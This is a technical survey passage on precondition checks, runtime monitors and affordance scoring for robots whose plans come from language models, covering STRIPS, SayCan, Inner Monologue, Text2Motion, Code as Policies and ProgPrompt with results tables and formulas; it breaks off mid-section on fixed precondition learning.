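# Runtime monitors and precondition checks on robot actions generated by language models

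## How a robot plan is checked: preconditions, world state and monitors

Precondition checks and runtime monitors are software that sits between the part of a robot that chooses actions and the part that moves. They compare each proposed action with the robot's current record of its surroundings, and stop or change the action when the two conflict. The idea dates from the early 1970s. Roboticists have returned to it since 2022 because many robots now get their plans from large language models. These models can write a sensible-looking list of steps for almost any household request, but the list can include a step that is impossible in the robot's actual surroundings.

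### One action, from text to motor

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the salmon in the microwave, a task for which Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *PROGPROMPT*, had a language model write a short program. The model answers with steps: find the salmon, grab it, go to the microwave, put the salmon in. The model, together with any software built around it to produce plans, is the *planner*. Each step calls a *skill* by name, a short behaviour that the robot can already perform. For the checking software, the last step might look like this:

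```
putin(salmon, microwave)
  preconditions:  holding(salmon), near(microwave), open(microwave)
  effects:        in(salmon, microwave) becomes true
                  holding(salmon) becomes false
```

A *precondition* is a condition that must hold before the robot carries out an action. An *effect* is a change the software assumes the action will make. Both consist of *predicates*, true-or-false statements such as `open(microwave)` that a program can evaluate. The program needs a *state estimate* to evaluate them, which is what the robot's software currently takes to be true of the world, based on sensors, memory or a simulator.

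The plan to put the fish in the microwave works only if the door is open, but nobody mentioned the door, and the state estimate lists it as closed. The checker looks up the action's three preconditions, finds two true and one false, and blocks the action before any command reaches the arm. Without this check, the robot would push the fish against the closed door.

Opening the door would fix this, but that action has its own preconditions, including a free hand. If the robot has a single gripper and is holding the salmon in it, `open(microwave)` also fails its check. The robot has to put the salmon down, open the door and pick the salmon up again. The state estimate then records the door as open, the checker allows `putin`, and the motion software plans the arm's path and drives the motors.

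Working systems run much the same sequence. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) lists the routine for a wheeled robot. The software tests the action's preconditions, gets a route from the navigation software, checks the route against a learned rule about factors such as speed and clearance, starts the robot moving, and then enters the action's effects in its world model. It copies those effects from the action's written description instead of measuring them. A valid plan also doesn't guarantee that the robot can follow it. In ten simulated search missions, every plan passed the validator, but three missions failed, and in those the navigation software abandoned between four and ten movements.

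Some systems therefore check the scene again after the action. In an example from *PLanAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged from an image that the gripper was empty and a can stood on the table, which satisfied both preconditions for picking up the can. That judgement took about 11 seconds. An effect check on the same action failed because the gripper was holding nothing.

The world can also change during an action. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a robot must put a dumbbell into a laundry basket and a cat jumps into the basket during the lift. Every precondition held when the action began, so detecting the cat requires a *monitor*, a component that watches actions and states during execution and reports or stops violations.

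### False passes and false blocks

A check can make two kinds of error. In a *false pass*, the check allows an action it should have blocked. For example, the door is closed but the state estimate lists it as open, so the fish hits the glass. In a *false block*, the check blocks an acceptable action, such as when the door is open but the state estimate lists it as closed.

Many checks produce a score, and the choice of threshold determines the mix of errors. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) uses such a check for software that operates a computer rather than a robot. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, answers yes or no to whether an action should run now, and the check blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives fewer false passes but more false blocks.

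The state estimate often cannot show whether a precondition holds. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a rover that makes repairs at an uncrewed lunar outpost, where the inventory list may be wrong. Each predicate is marked true, false or undecided. After the start, only physical evidence can change a value, and the planner's assertions do not count as evidence. Blocking every action with an undecided precondition until a sensor has settled the matter would be safe but slow, and trusting the planner would be faster but sometimes disastrous. The rover therefore takes reversible actions on the assumption that their undecided preconditions hold, but delays irreversible ones until measurements have confirmed every precondition.

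In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensors, the rover never carried out a hazardous action, while a rule that always acted on assumption carried one out in 7% of trials. The rover's median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a rule that verified everything before every action. These results depend on accurate sensors and on someone having correctly labelled the irreversible actions in advance.

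### Can it be done, and may it be done

A check can test whether the robot is able to perform an action in its current situation (*feasibility*) or whether it should be allowed to (*safety*). For example, a closed door can make an action impossible, but many possible actions are still unsafe.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a collision-free path may still end with an electronic device in water. They let commercial language models control robot arms, and they show Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into a bowl of water. A feasibility check would have allowed this, because the phone was within reach, the bowl was there and the path was clear. Without added safeguards, the six models they tested caused harm in 9% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and on whether the arm was simulated or real. These figures include potential harm, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand.

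The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes several ways a plan to "wash the cup" can fail before it starts. A plan that mixes incompatible cleaning agents breaks a rule, while one that puts the cup out of reach is infeasible. The planner may also lack information, as when there are several cups and the request does not specify which one to wash. Checking predicates about the sink would not identify the right cup.

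The same checker can handle both questions. On the lunar outpost, removing a module from a powered unit destroys the connector, so flight rules require approval from Earth. Huang and colleagues write that approval as another precondition of the removal. It starts out undecided, and only a reply from the ground can settle it. The checker then treats "Earth has agreed" the same way as "the bay is open".

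Some safety rules, however, apply to more than one action. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a checker that goes through the whole plan before the robot moves and computes the state each step should produce: what the robot holds, which doors are open, which appliances are on, and how near people are. Some of its conditions, called guards, must hold just before a particular type of action, as a precondition does. Others, called invariants, must hold in every state, and a third set describes dangers that must never become true.

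The distinction between feasibility and safety checks matters most when a check wrongly passes an action. A false pass on feasibility is usually obvious at once, because the door does not move or the gripper closes on air, and the robot can often try again. A false pass on safety can look like success, as when the robot follows an instruction to put a phone in water. Safety conditions are also harder for designers to list, since no list of the conditions on a real action is ever complete.

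### STRIPS and Shakey

The microwave example follows a form that is more than fifty years old. From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute worked on a mobile robot nicknamed Shakey, which had a limited ability to perceive and model its environment, according to *Shakey the Robot*. Shakey planned its actions with a program called STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson presented in *STRIPS* (1971). The program represented the world as a set of logical statements and described each action by what had to be true beforehand and what would change.

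Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give the action of going through door *d* from room *r1* to room *r2*. Its precondition is that the robot is in *r1* and that *d* connects the two rooms. Its "delete list" removes any statement about which room the robot is in, and its "add list" inserts the statement that the robot is in *r2*. In symbols, if the precondition of action $a$ follows from the model $S$, then applying $a$ produces

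$$S' = (S \setminus \mathrm{delete}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

Anything that neither list mentions stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) adopted this convention in *STRIPS* to avoid the separate axiom that an earlier approach needed to establish, for instance, that boxes stay put when the robot moves. The convention also means that the microwave example need not state that the robot is still near the microwave afterwards.

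STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions leading from the current model to one in which the goal was true. Before returning a plan, it proved that each action's preconditions would hold when that action was due. The proof applied only to the model, and the robot had to move boxes in real rooms, so a second program, PLANEX1, supervised execution. For each point in the plan, PLANEX1 worked out the smallest set of statements that had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed. Before every step, it checked these sets, starting from the end of the plan, until it found one that the current model satisfied, then carried out the step that followed. This let it skip work that was already done and repeat work that had failed. If no set matched, it called STRIPS again.

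*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces an imagined run similar to the salmon story. The robot must push three boxes together, and its model wrongly lists a door as open. The check passes because it can only test against the model. The robot drives to the door, finds it closed and corrects the model. No set of statements now matches the model, so STRIPS makes a new plan that goes through two other doors. In present terms, this is a false pass caused by a bad state estimate, followed by a repair.

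### When the planner stopped proving its plans

A plan from STRIPS could fail only because its model of the world was wrong or an action did not work as described. A plan from a language model can also fail because the plan itself is wrong. Generating the text of a plan does not prove that step four leaves the world in the condition that step five needs. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) state in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that a language model is neither *sound* (guaranteed to return only valid plans) nor *complete* (guaranteed to find a plan if there is one).

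A language model can often produce valid plans without guaranteeing that they are valid. On 360 newly generated planning problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for 245, while the best of three conventional planners found them for 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Some of the valid plans ran to several hundred steps. Corrêa and colleagues still relied on a separate validation program to check every plan and reject those that failed. Their problems also came with a complete written list of actions, preconditions and starting facts, which a robot in a kitchen would not have. Better planners will presumably leave the checker fewer logical errors to catch, so a larger share of its work will be detecting unexpected conditions in the room and actions that are possible but dangerous.

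### What happens after a failed check

The system can *halt*. The lunar rover may end a run in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. Zhu and colleagues' design checks the user's original request and ends the task if the request is unsafe. Halting needs no further planning, but it leaves the task unfinished, with the salmon still on the counter. Halting mid-movement can also be hazardous, for example if the arm is holding a full cup above a laptop.

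It can *correct* the action without consulting the planner, for example by inserting `open(microwave)` or substituting a safer action. Nukapotula and colleagues use substitution when they add their motion rule to an existing driving program. If an action would break the rule, their software replaces it with the candidate whose predicted path satisfies the rule by the widest margin.

After blocking an action, the system can also tell the planner why and ask for another, which is known as *re-prompting*. Zhu and colleagues use it for single actions, sending each rejected movement back to the planner with new camera images. It can produce repairs that no engineer listed in advance, but the new action comes from the same planner and must be checked too. Re-prompting is also slow. In tests by Nukapotula and colleagues, the robot stood still for 18 seconds when it needed a new plan from the language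 model. By comparison, when a person stepped in front of the robot, the software took under a quarter of a second to mark the spot as an obstacle and reissue the route.

Many systems combine these responses. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison on 800 simulated episodes with one fixed set of skills. The robot succeeded in 74.0% of them when it could replan, swap skills or insert recovery steps after a failure, and in 63.9% when it could not.

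The following sections describe the checks in roughly chronological order, starting with the first ones roboticists built for language-model planners in 2022.

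## SayCan (2022): weighing a proposed action by its chance of success

SayCan, a planning system for kitchen robots from Google and Everyday Robots, uses one number per skill in place of written preconditions (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, 2022). This number, the skill's *affordance value*, is the estimated probability that the skill will succeed if the robot starts it now. An affordance is an action that the present situation makes possible. In an example from *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is right next to it, but not when the hand is across the room and the gripper would close without grasping anything.

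### Two scores for every skill

A language model that writes freely may suggest using a vacuum cleaner on a spilled drink, even if the robot doesn't have one. SayCan avoids this by having the model score text instead of writing it. Engineers supply a fixed list of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge", and the software reads the probability that the model assigns to each label as the next line of the plan. No label mentions a vacuum cleaner, so the robot can never choose one. However, the robot can't do a task that needs a skill outside the list, a limitation that *Physical AI* still notes in 2026.

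The system then repeats four steps:

1. The language model scores every label, given the request and the steps chosen so far.
2. A second set of functions estimates each skill's chance of success in the current state, using the camera image for skills such as picking things up.
3. The software multiplies the two numbers for each skill and selects the skill with the highest product.
4. The robot carries out that skill, and the software adds its label to the plan. The loop ends when the label "done" wins.

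In symbols, the chosen skill is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of skills, $\ell_\pi$ is the label of skill $\pi$, $i$ is the instruction, $s$ is the current state and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill succeeds. The first factor is the affordance value and the second is the language score.

The product assumes that a skill that fails never advances the request, and that a skill that succeeds advances it with a probability equal to its language score. The second assumption is only approximate, because a language model's probability for a line of text also depends on its wording. Ahn and colleagues warn that a misspelled label, or one with "a" in place of "an", can distort the scores.

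### Why the value is a probability

The affordance values for picking things up come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error using numerical rewards. An attempt earns a reward of 1 at the end if the skill succeeded and 0 if it did not. A *value function* estimates the total reward that will follow from a given state. With these rewards, that expected total is

$$V(s) = 1 \cdot P(\text{success} \mid s) + 0 \cdot P(\text{failure} \mid s) = P(\text{success} \mid s).$$

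The equality holds only if a late reward counts as much as an early one. Many systems multiply the reward by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ for each step of delay, so the value depends on both how likely success is and how soon it comes. With $\gamma = 0.95$, certain success after ten steps is worth $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, the same as a 60% chance of immediate success. In *Dream What I Can*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a related score with this discount and note that it does not give the probability of success within a fixed time.

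The training method is *temporal-difference learning*. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for taking a small movement $a$ in state $s$, and moves that estimate towards

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state and movement. Suppose the estimate is 0.6 as the gripper nears a can and 0.9 once the fingers have closed around it. Training then raises the first estimate towards 0.9. At the last step the target is simply the reward, 1 or 0. Over many attempts the final results work their way back to the starting positions. The skill's value in a state is the $Q$ of the best available movement.

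On the actual robot the number is a rougher guide. Ahn and colleagues learned the values in simulation, but moved the arm with a different controller that imitated human demonstrations, because it succeeded more often. The value therefore estimates the success of one controller while the robot runs another. The raw values also needed rescaling. For "pick up" skills they ran from about 0.2 when the action was impossible to about 0.5 when it succeeded, so the software converts a raw value $v$ with

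$$A_{\text{pick}} = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2},\, 0,\, 1\right),$$

where "clamp" cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

In the main experiments, only the "pick up" skills had learned values. The values for "go to" and "find" depended on the distance to a known location. "Put down" always had a value of 1 because the designers expected the language model to propose it only after a "pick up". "Done" had a value of 0.1.

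### When an impossible action still wins

In a constructed example, a person asks for an apple when none is in view. The table compares two skills under two sets of language scores.

| Case | Skill | Language score | Affordance value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pick up the apple | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| A | find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | **0.270** |
| B | pick up the apple | 0.98 | 0.05 | **0.049** |
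| B | find an apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

In case A, the language model rates the impossible action highest, but the affordance value corrects for this and the robot goes to look for an apple. In case B, the affordance values are the same, but the robot reaches for an apple that is not there.

Write $L$ for a language score and $A$ for an affordance value. "Pick up" wins when $L_{\text{pick}} A_{\text{pick}} > L_{\text{find}} A_{\text{find}}$, which rearranges to

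$$\frac{L_{\text{pick}}}{L_{\text{find}}} > \frac{A_{\text{find}}}{A_{\text{pick}}} = \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 18.$$

The language model's scores favor "pick up" by a factor of 2 in case A and 98 in case B. A large enough factor will outweigh any affordance value above zero, so multiplying by a low affordance value makes a skill less likely to be chosen but doesn't rule it out. SayCan also uses the product only to rank the skills, with no minimum score for the winner, so in case B the robot starts an action with a 5% chance of success.

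The rescaling can turn this weighting into a veto on "pick up" actions. A raw "pick up" value of 0.2 or less becomes exactly 0, so the skill's product is also 0 and it loses to any option with a positive product, which always includes "done". An affordance value of 0.05 corresponds to a raw value of 0.215, so in case B a drop of 0.015 in the network's output would have blocked the action. The value for "put down" stays at 1 even when the gripper is empty, so only the language score can lower its product.

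### Results in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills involving 17 objects, and used the more reliable ones in their tests. They gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. Three people judged each plan and each run, which counted as a success if at least two of them agreed that it was. The planning figures below come from the mock kitchen. "Without values" means the software used the language score alone.

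| Type of instruction | Number | Planned correctly | Planned without values | Carried out, mock kitchen | Carried out, real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 87% |
| Abstract nouns ("a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% | 47% | 40% |
| Abstract verbs ("restock") | 15 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 73% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Dependent on current state | 11 | 64% | 18% | 55% | 55% |
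| Written by the public | 15 | 87% | 67% | 87% | 60% |
| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% | 47% | 47% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% | 60% |

The values helped most on instructions where the right first step depended on the robot's state. One such instruction was to put a Coke can on the far counter, with the robot starting beside the user, at the table, or at the table with the can already in its hand. The right first step differs in each case, although the wording is the same. The values raised the success rate on these instructions from 18% to 64%, which is a large rise but amounts to seven instructions out of 11 instead of two. When the request spelled out the steps, the values made no difference.

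The overall gain also depends on which version SayCan is compared with. In another version without values, the language model wrote its plan freely and the software matched each line to the nearest skill label. 74% of that version's plans were correct, so SayCan's gain over it is 10 points instead of 17.

Replacing the language model PaLM with the weaker FLAN lowered overall planning success from 84% to 70%, but success on state-dependent instructions stayed at 64%. The affordance values apparently limited performance on those instructions, and Ahn and colleagues attribute most of the failures there to these values. Across all instructions, they traced 35% of planning errors to affordances and 65% to the language model. About 16 plans failed, so roughly six of the errors came from affordances.

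In the real kitchen, the robot planned 81% of instructions correctly but completed only 60%. For a later test with drawers, SayCan replaced the learned value with a simple rule that every drawer skill is possible if the robot is next to the drawer. The plans for all 21 requests were correct, but only 33% of the runs succeeded. The others failed mainly because the robot did not open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

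### Failure despite a high value

SayCan adds a skill's label to the plan after the robot has tried it, whether or not it worked. If the gripper drops the can, the plan still lists the can as picked up. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) kept SayCan's value functions in the same kind of kitchen and added feedback after each skill. A learned image classifier reported in words whether the skill had succeeded, and in one version a person also listed the objects in view. The language model received this feedback before the next skill was chosen.

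Over 120 runs, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks. Adding success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding object lists as well raised it to 60.4%. Much of the difference came from runs in which the experimenters deliberately made skills fail. In those runs, SayCan completed none of the tasks that combined driving and handling objects, while the full system completed 75%. A human supplied the object lists, so the 60.4% figure depends on near-perfect perception, and 48.7% is the better guide to what the robot could do unaided.

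This feedback checks an action's effects, so it cannot prevent the first failed attempt. When the classifier missed a success, the robot repeated a finished step, and when it reported a false success, the planner continued as if the step were done. Huang and colleagues also saw planners ignore the feedback and propose skills involving objects that were not in the scene. They used affordance values only in the product that scored each action and never gave them to the language model as text, so the model's input showed which action had been selected but not that another was infeasible.

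Detecting success remains difficult. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) describes a robot that uses a vision-language model to decide when a step is complete. If the model wrongly judges a step complete, the arm stops too early, which can ruin all the steps that follow. Each extra query adds another chance of that error, so the robot does not query the model at regular intervals.

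### Possible but unsafe

The reward used to learn an affordance value depends only on whether the robot completed the skill. If a robot reliably drops a phone into a bowl of water, as in the example from Zhu and colleagues, that skill should get a high value, and practice would raise it. Human raters did remove demonstrations from SayCan's training data when the robot had hit its surroundings. This changed how the arm learned to move, but the affordance value still has no term for harm.

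One remedy is to multiply by another factor. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, combined the language model with several such scores and applied them to each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at one step. The next token $w_n$ is the one that maximises

$$p_{\text{LLM}}(w_n \mid w_{1:n-1}, \ell)\; p_G(w_{1:n} \mid s),$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $p_G$ is the product of the scores for feasibility, safety and the user's preferences. While the command reads only "pick up", the feasibility score is high if the robot can pick up anything at all. It becomes specific when the object's name appears.

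The safety score is a written rule. In simulated box-packing tasks, where knives and red boxes were the hazards, it checked whether the command contained the word "red" or "knife". If it did, Huang and colleagues set the score to a tiny positive number $\epsilon$ rather than zero, to stop the whole product from vanishing. In principle, the language model could still assign a hazardous command a high enough probability to override this "hard" rule, although a very small $\epsilon$ makes that unlikely. Once "knife" is in the command, every continuation contains it and receives the same penalty, so the rule no longer affects which one is chosen. The rule would also miss a hazard described in other words.

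Success on the box-packing tasks rose from 11% with the language model alone to 79% with the simplest version of the method. That gain reflects the feasibility and preference scores as well as the safety rule. The method also required far less computation than SayCan, which scores every complete skill label. In one comparison, SayCan processed about 114 times as many tokens as the simplest version and succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the simplest version.

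### What follows later

An affordance value estimates the chance that a single skill will succeed from a given state, but how the robot carries out that skill can determine whether the next one is possible. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must use a hook to pull a distant block closer. Several grips will lift the hook, but only some let the robot pull with it. "Pick up the hook" can therefore have a high value and still leave the robot unable to pull the block.

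Their system looks for a whole sequence before the robot moves. It predicts the state after each skill, adjusts details such as the grip, and estimates the chance that the entire sequence succeeds as

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} Q_t(s_t, a_t),$$

where $H$ is the number of skills and $a_t$ now stands for the settings of skill $t$, such as the grip position. Five skills with a value of 0.9 each have a joint chance of about 0.59. *Text2Motion* solved 82% of a set of tabletop tasks, against 13% for earlier language-based planners. On the first two tasks, a version of SayCan and a version of Inner Monologue completed 50% to 80% of the intermediate goals but stayed at or below 20% overall success, because early choices had spoiled later steps. The comparison assumes that the robot knows where all the relevant objects are. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) still uses the same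 objective: a plan must suit the instruction, and every skill in it must succeed.

*Text2Motion* also has an explicit blocking threshold. A learned value can be wrongly high in situations unlike those in training, for example when the planner proposes placing a dish that the robot is not holding. The software therefore asks several separately trained networks for a value and rejects the skill if their answers vary too much:

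$$\mathrm{Var}_i\,[\,Q_i(s_t,a_t)\,] \ge \epsilon_\psi,$$

with a threshold $\epsilon_\psi$ calibrated for each skill $\psi$. The test blocks actions about which the networks disagree, so it cannot catch an error that they all share. Lin and colleagues gave the SayCan version the same test, which suggests that looking ahead accounts for most of its disadvantage.

### Unfamiliar rooms

SayCan's correct planning fell by only three points when it moved from the mock kitchen to the real one, but that was a mild change. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Skill Grounding for Embodied Instruction-Following in Cross-Domain Environments*, tested harder changes in VirtualHome, a household simulator. They trained SayCan's affordance function in one environment, then changed the objects' positions, the objects' condition, or the look of the rooms. Between 31% and 40% of the skills SayCan then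 planned were impossible to carry out, which means the affordance function, whose only purpose was to estimate feasibility, had wrongly passed them.

Their own system, SemGro, replaces the affordance value with a yes-or-no judgement. One model lists the objects in view and their states, and a language model decides whether the proposed skill is executable. If it is not, the planner breaks the skill into simpler ones instead of running it. With this system, 79% to 97% of planned skills were executable. The judgement accounts for only part of this result. When Shin and colleagues switched it off and allowed only the simplest skills, about 90% to 93% were executable, although the plans were much worse. Part of SemGro's advantage probably comes from using simpler skills when a complex one does not fit the room.

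### Scores and thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Most later systems still use the estimate as a score. *ConceptBot* (2025) computes almost the same product as SayCan. It samples the next action from the language model several times, counts how often each action appears, multiplies that count by a feasibility score based on the objects' properties, and selects the action with the highest result. The argument about ratios also applies to ConceptBot.

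A skill's chance of success can now be estimated without robot training. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025) gives a language model the instruction, the observation, the list of objects and the skill's program code, and asks how likely the skill is to succeed. The software computes a confidence score from the model's token probabilities rather than from a written answer. This avoids months of data collection, but a language model used as the checker may make the same mistakes about the room as the planner.

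*Pre-Manipulation Alignment Prediction with Parallel Deep State-Space and Transformer Models* (2025) trains a dedicated predictor to estimate, before the arm moves, whether an attempt is likely to succeed. Part of the paper's argument is that this saves time, because a system that replans only after checking the result must fail once before it can improve.

In robotic assembly, *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) estimates failure rates from records of past runs. The planner penalizes steps with high failure rates but can still choose them. For now, people respond to high failure rates by hand, such as by adding a camera check before the step or choosing a less worn brick.

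Value functions have also grown larger. *SeeQ* (2026) builds them on large vision-language models and uses them to estimate progress on the current subtask, which is easier to learn than eventual success in a long task. Gao and colleagues plan with images of intermediate goals instead of a list of named skills. They choose those images from videos by balancing progress against *reachability*, a measure of how readily the robot can get from one image to the next. Low reachability adds a penalty, but the software sets a minimum reachability before taking the logarithm, which keeps the penalty finite. A step with zero reachability can therefore remain in the sequence if the rest of the score outweighs the penalty.

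In *HELM*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a learned predictor to block movements that are likely to fail. If the predicted chance of failure exceeds 0.65, the software starts a recovery procedure instead of executing the movement. They tested the system only in simulation, and it checks motor commands rather than named skills.

*Mitigating Cross-Modal Distraction and Ensuring Geometric Feasibility via Affordance-Guided and Self-Consistent MLLMs* (2025) still calls its check "skill affordance", but builds it from hand-designed predicates for a robot that serves food with a spoon. These test whether the spoon is in the robot's hand, whether it holds food, whether an obstacle blocks the dumbwaiter door, and whether the target is within reach. If the planner selects a skill whose conditions are false, the software blocks it, however confident the language model is, and re-prompts the planner.

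## Preconditions as program code, from ProgPrompt in 2022 to separate checkers in 2026

SayCan's language model chooses from a fixed list of labels, so the conditions on each action are in the affordance values, not in the plan. In September 2022, two groups of researchers instead had a language model write its plan as a computer program. A program can contain tests as well as actions, so the model could write each step's preconditions into the plan.

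### Programs that read the sensors as they run

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, prompted a code-writing model with the names of functions that the robot offers and a few example instructions with matching programs. The model answers a new instruction with a new program. For "move right until you see the apple", the program amounts to this:

```
while not detect_object("apple"):
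    move_right()
```

The first function runs an object detector on the camera image, and the second drives the robot. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on what the camera shows during the movement. If the program calls an undefined function, the software prompts the model to write that one too.

The condition in such a loop serves partly as a precondition. In another example, the program moves the gripper towards a Coke can until a function reports that the can is between the fingers, and only then closes them. Neither loop handles a missing apple or can, so the robot would keep moving. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every instruction is feasible, and that they cannot tell in advance whether a program is correct.

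They do run a safety check on each program first, but it examines only the code. It rejects import statements, names that begin with two underscores, and calls to `exec` and `eval`, Python functions that run text as code. These restrictions limit what the program can do to the computer, but a program that tells the robot to reach for a missing cup still passes the check.

The programs completed 97% of multi-step tasks of a familiar type on a simulated tabletop, and 80% when both the instructions and the objects were new. However, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes perception in these programs as "trusted, not verified". No part of the program tests the outlines and positions that the perception functions return, so an early error can affect every later line.

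### The salmon program

ProgPrompt, built by Singh and colleagues, makes the checks explicit. Its prompt lists the available actions and the objects in the scene, followed by three complete example programs for putting a wine glass in a cabinet, throwing away a lime and washing a mug. The prompt ends with the name of a new function, and the model writes its body. The examples contain assertions, so the model writes assertions too.

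An *assertion* is a line stating that something must be true at that point. In ordinary Python, a false assertion stops the program. ProgPrompt adds an `else` line with a recovery action, as at the end of its program for putting salmon in the microwave:

```
assert('microwave' is 'opened')
else: open('microwave')
putin('salmon', 'microwave')
```

The whole program has two main steps and four assertions.

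| Main step | Assertion before it | Recovery if false |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the salmon | The robot is close to the salmon | Find the salmon |
| Put the salmon in the microwave | The salmon is in the robot's hands | Find the salmon, then grab it |
| | The robot is close to the microwave | Find the microwave |
| | The microwave is open | Open the microwave |

Suppose the robot starts across the room and the microwave is closed. The first assertion fails, so the robot finds the salmon, then grabs it. The second assertion is true if the grasp worked. If the salmon slipped, the assertion fails and the robot tries again, so this line checks the effect of the last action as well as a precondition of the next. The third assertion fails, so the robot goes to the microwave. The fourth also fails, so the robot opens the door and then puts the salmon in.

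These are the same conditions the checker used in the opening example, but each now has its own repair, so the system doesn't need to re-prompt the planner. However, the program doesn't test whether the robot can carry out a repair, and it doesn't repeat the assertion afterwards. If the robot's only gripper is holding the salmon, `open('microwave')` fails and the next line pushes the fish against the closed door.

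Singh and colleagues tested the programs in VirtualHome, which records the exact state of every object. To check an assertion, the software copied the relevant part of this record into a prompt and asked the language model whether the assertion held, although ordinary code could have looked up, for example, whether the microwave was open. A language model therefore both wrote and judged each condition, but it had accurate information for the judgement.

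### What the assertions added

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of the assertions and recovery actions by removing them from the example programs. They ran each version five times on ten household tasks, using GPT-3. They also varied the comments, which are short English notes, such as "grab salmon", above a group of lines.

| Comments | Assertions and recovery | Success rate | Share of actions executable | Share of goal conditions met |
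|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Yes | No | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| No | No | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

In 50 runs per version, the assertions account for three more successes in the version with comments and six more in the version without them. The effect is real but small, and its cause is unclear. The assertions may have caught errors, or the examples may have reminded the model that doors need opening. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it removed the assertions and the recovery actions together.

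Although the assertions check preconditions, adding them raised the share of executable actions by only 0.02 in the versions with comments and lowered it by 0.03 in those without, possibly because recovery actions can also fail and each failure counts against the total. Adding comments had a much larger effect, raising the share from 0.65 to 0.84 in the versions with assertions.

Results also differed widely between tasks. The robot put salmon in the fridge in all five runs, but it never completed "microwave salmon", where 76% of its actions were executable. When it tried to make toast, all of its actions were executable, but it still failed in every run. Some of these failures may be due to the scoring, which accepted only one final arrangement of the objects per task.

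Singh and colleagues left the assertions out of their tests on a physical arm, citing real-world uncertainty. Their setup could not track the state of the scene reliably, and grasps sometimes slipped. The arm succeeded in seven of nine runs. One run failed because of the gripper and another because the model mistook a soup can for a bottle. ProgPrompt therefore measured the benefit of its assertions only in a simulator with a perfect state estimate. An assertion about the robot's hand should catch a slipping grasp, but only if the robot can tell what it is holding.

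### When the planner writes its own checks

A planner that writes its own checks can leave one out. Singh and colleagues describe programs that have the robot find an object inside a cabinet but include no step to open the cabinet. If the model fails to account for the closed door, it omits both the action that opens it and the assertion that checks whether it is open.

The planner can also write a check that shares its mistake. Suppose a model treats metal bowls as microwave-safe. It will plan to put one in the microwave, and it is unlikely to assert that the bowl is not metal. If it asserts that the bowl is microwave-safe, and the same model judges the assertion, the assertion will probably pass. Similarly, the sorting task would presumably still have failed if the planner had asserted that the soup can was a bottle.

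How much a check helps depends on how often it misses the planner's actual errors:

$$P(\text{false pass}) = P(\text{bad action}) \times P(\text{check misses it} \mid \text{bad action}).$$

If 10% of proposed actions are bad and the check misses a fifth of them, 2% of all proposals are bad actions that get through. If the check uses the same belief as the plan, it misses nearly all the bad actions, and the figure is close to 10%. Testing the check on randomly chosen true and false statements would not reveal this, because the planner's errors are not random.

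Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Code Models Are Zero-Shot Precondition Reasoners*, that the model writes new assertions for each program, so nobody can establish beforehand that they are adequate. They add that it is hard to guarantee that the model's next action will respect a condition it has just written.

An alternative is to work out one fixed set of preconditions for each action from recordings of successful tasks. A code model proposes many assertions for an action. The software runs every recorded task with each assertion in place and discards any assertion that makes a task fail. Of the rest, it keeps the strictest, which are those that hold in the fewest situations.

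With the preconditions fixed, Logeswaran and colleagues compared putting them in the model's prompt with having software reject any action that violated them and sample another. They tested both methods on dialogues about services such as restaurants and buses, where the system must, for example, obtain the city before it searches for a table. They gave the model one example dialogue.

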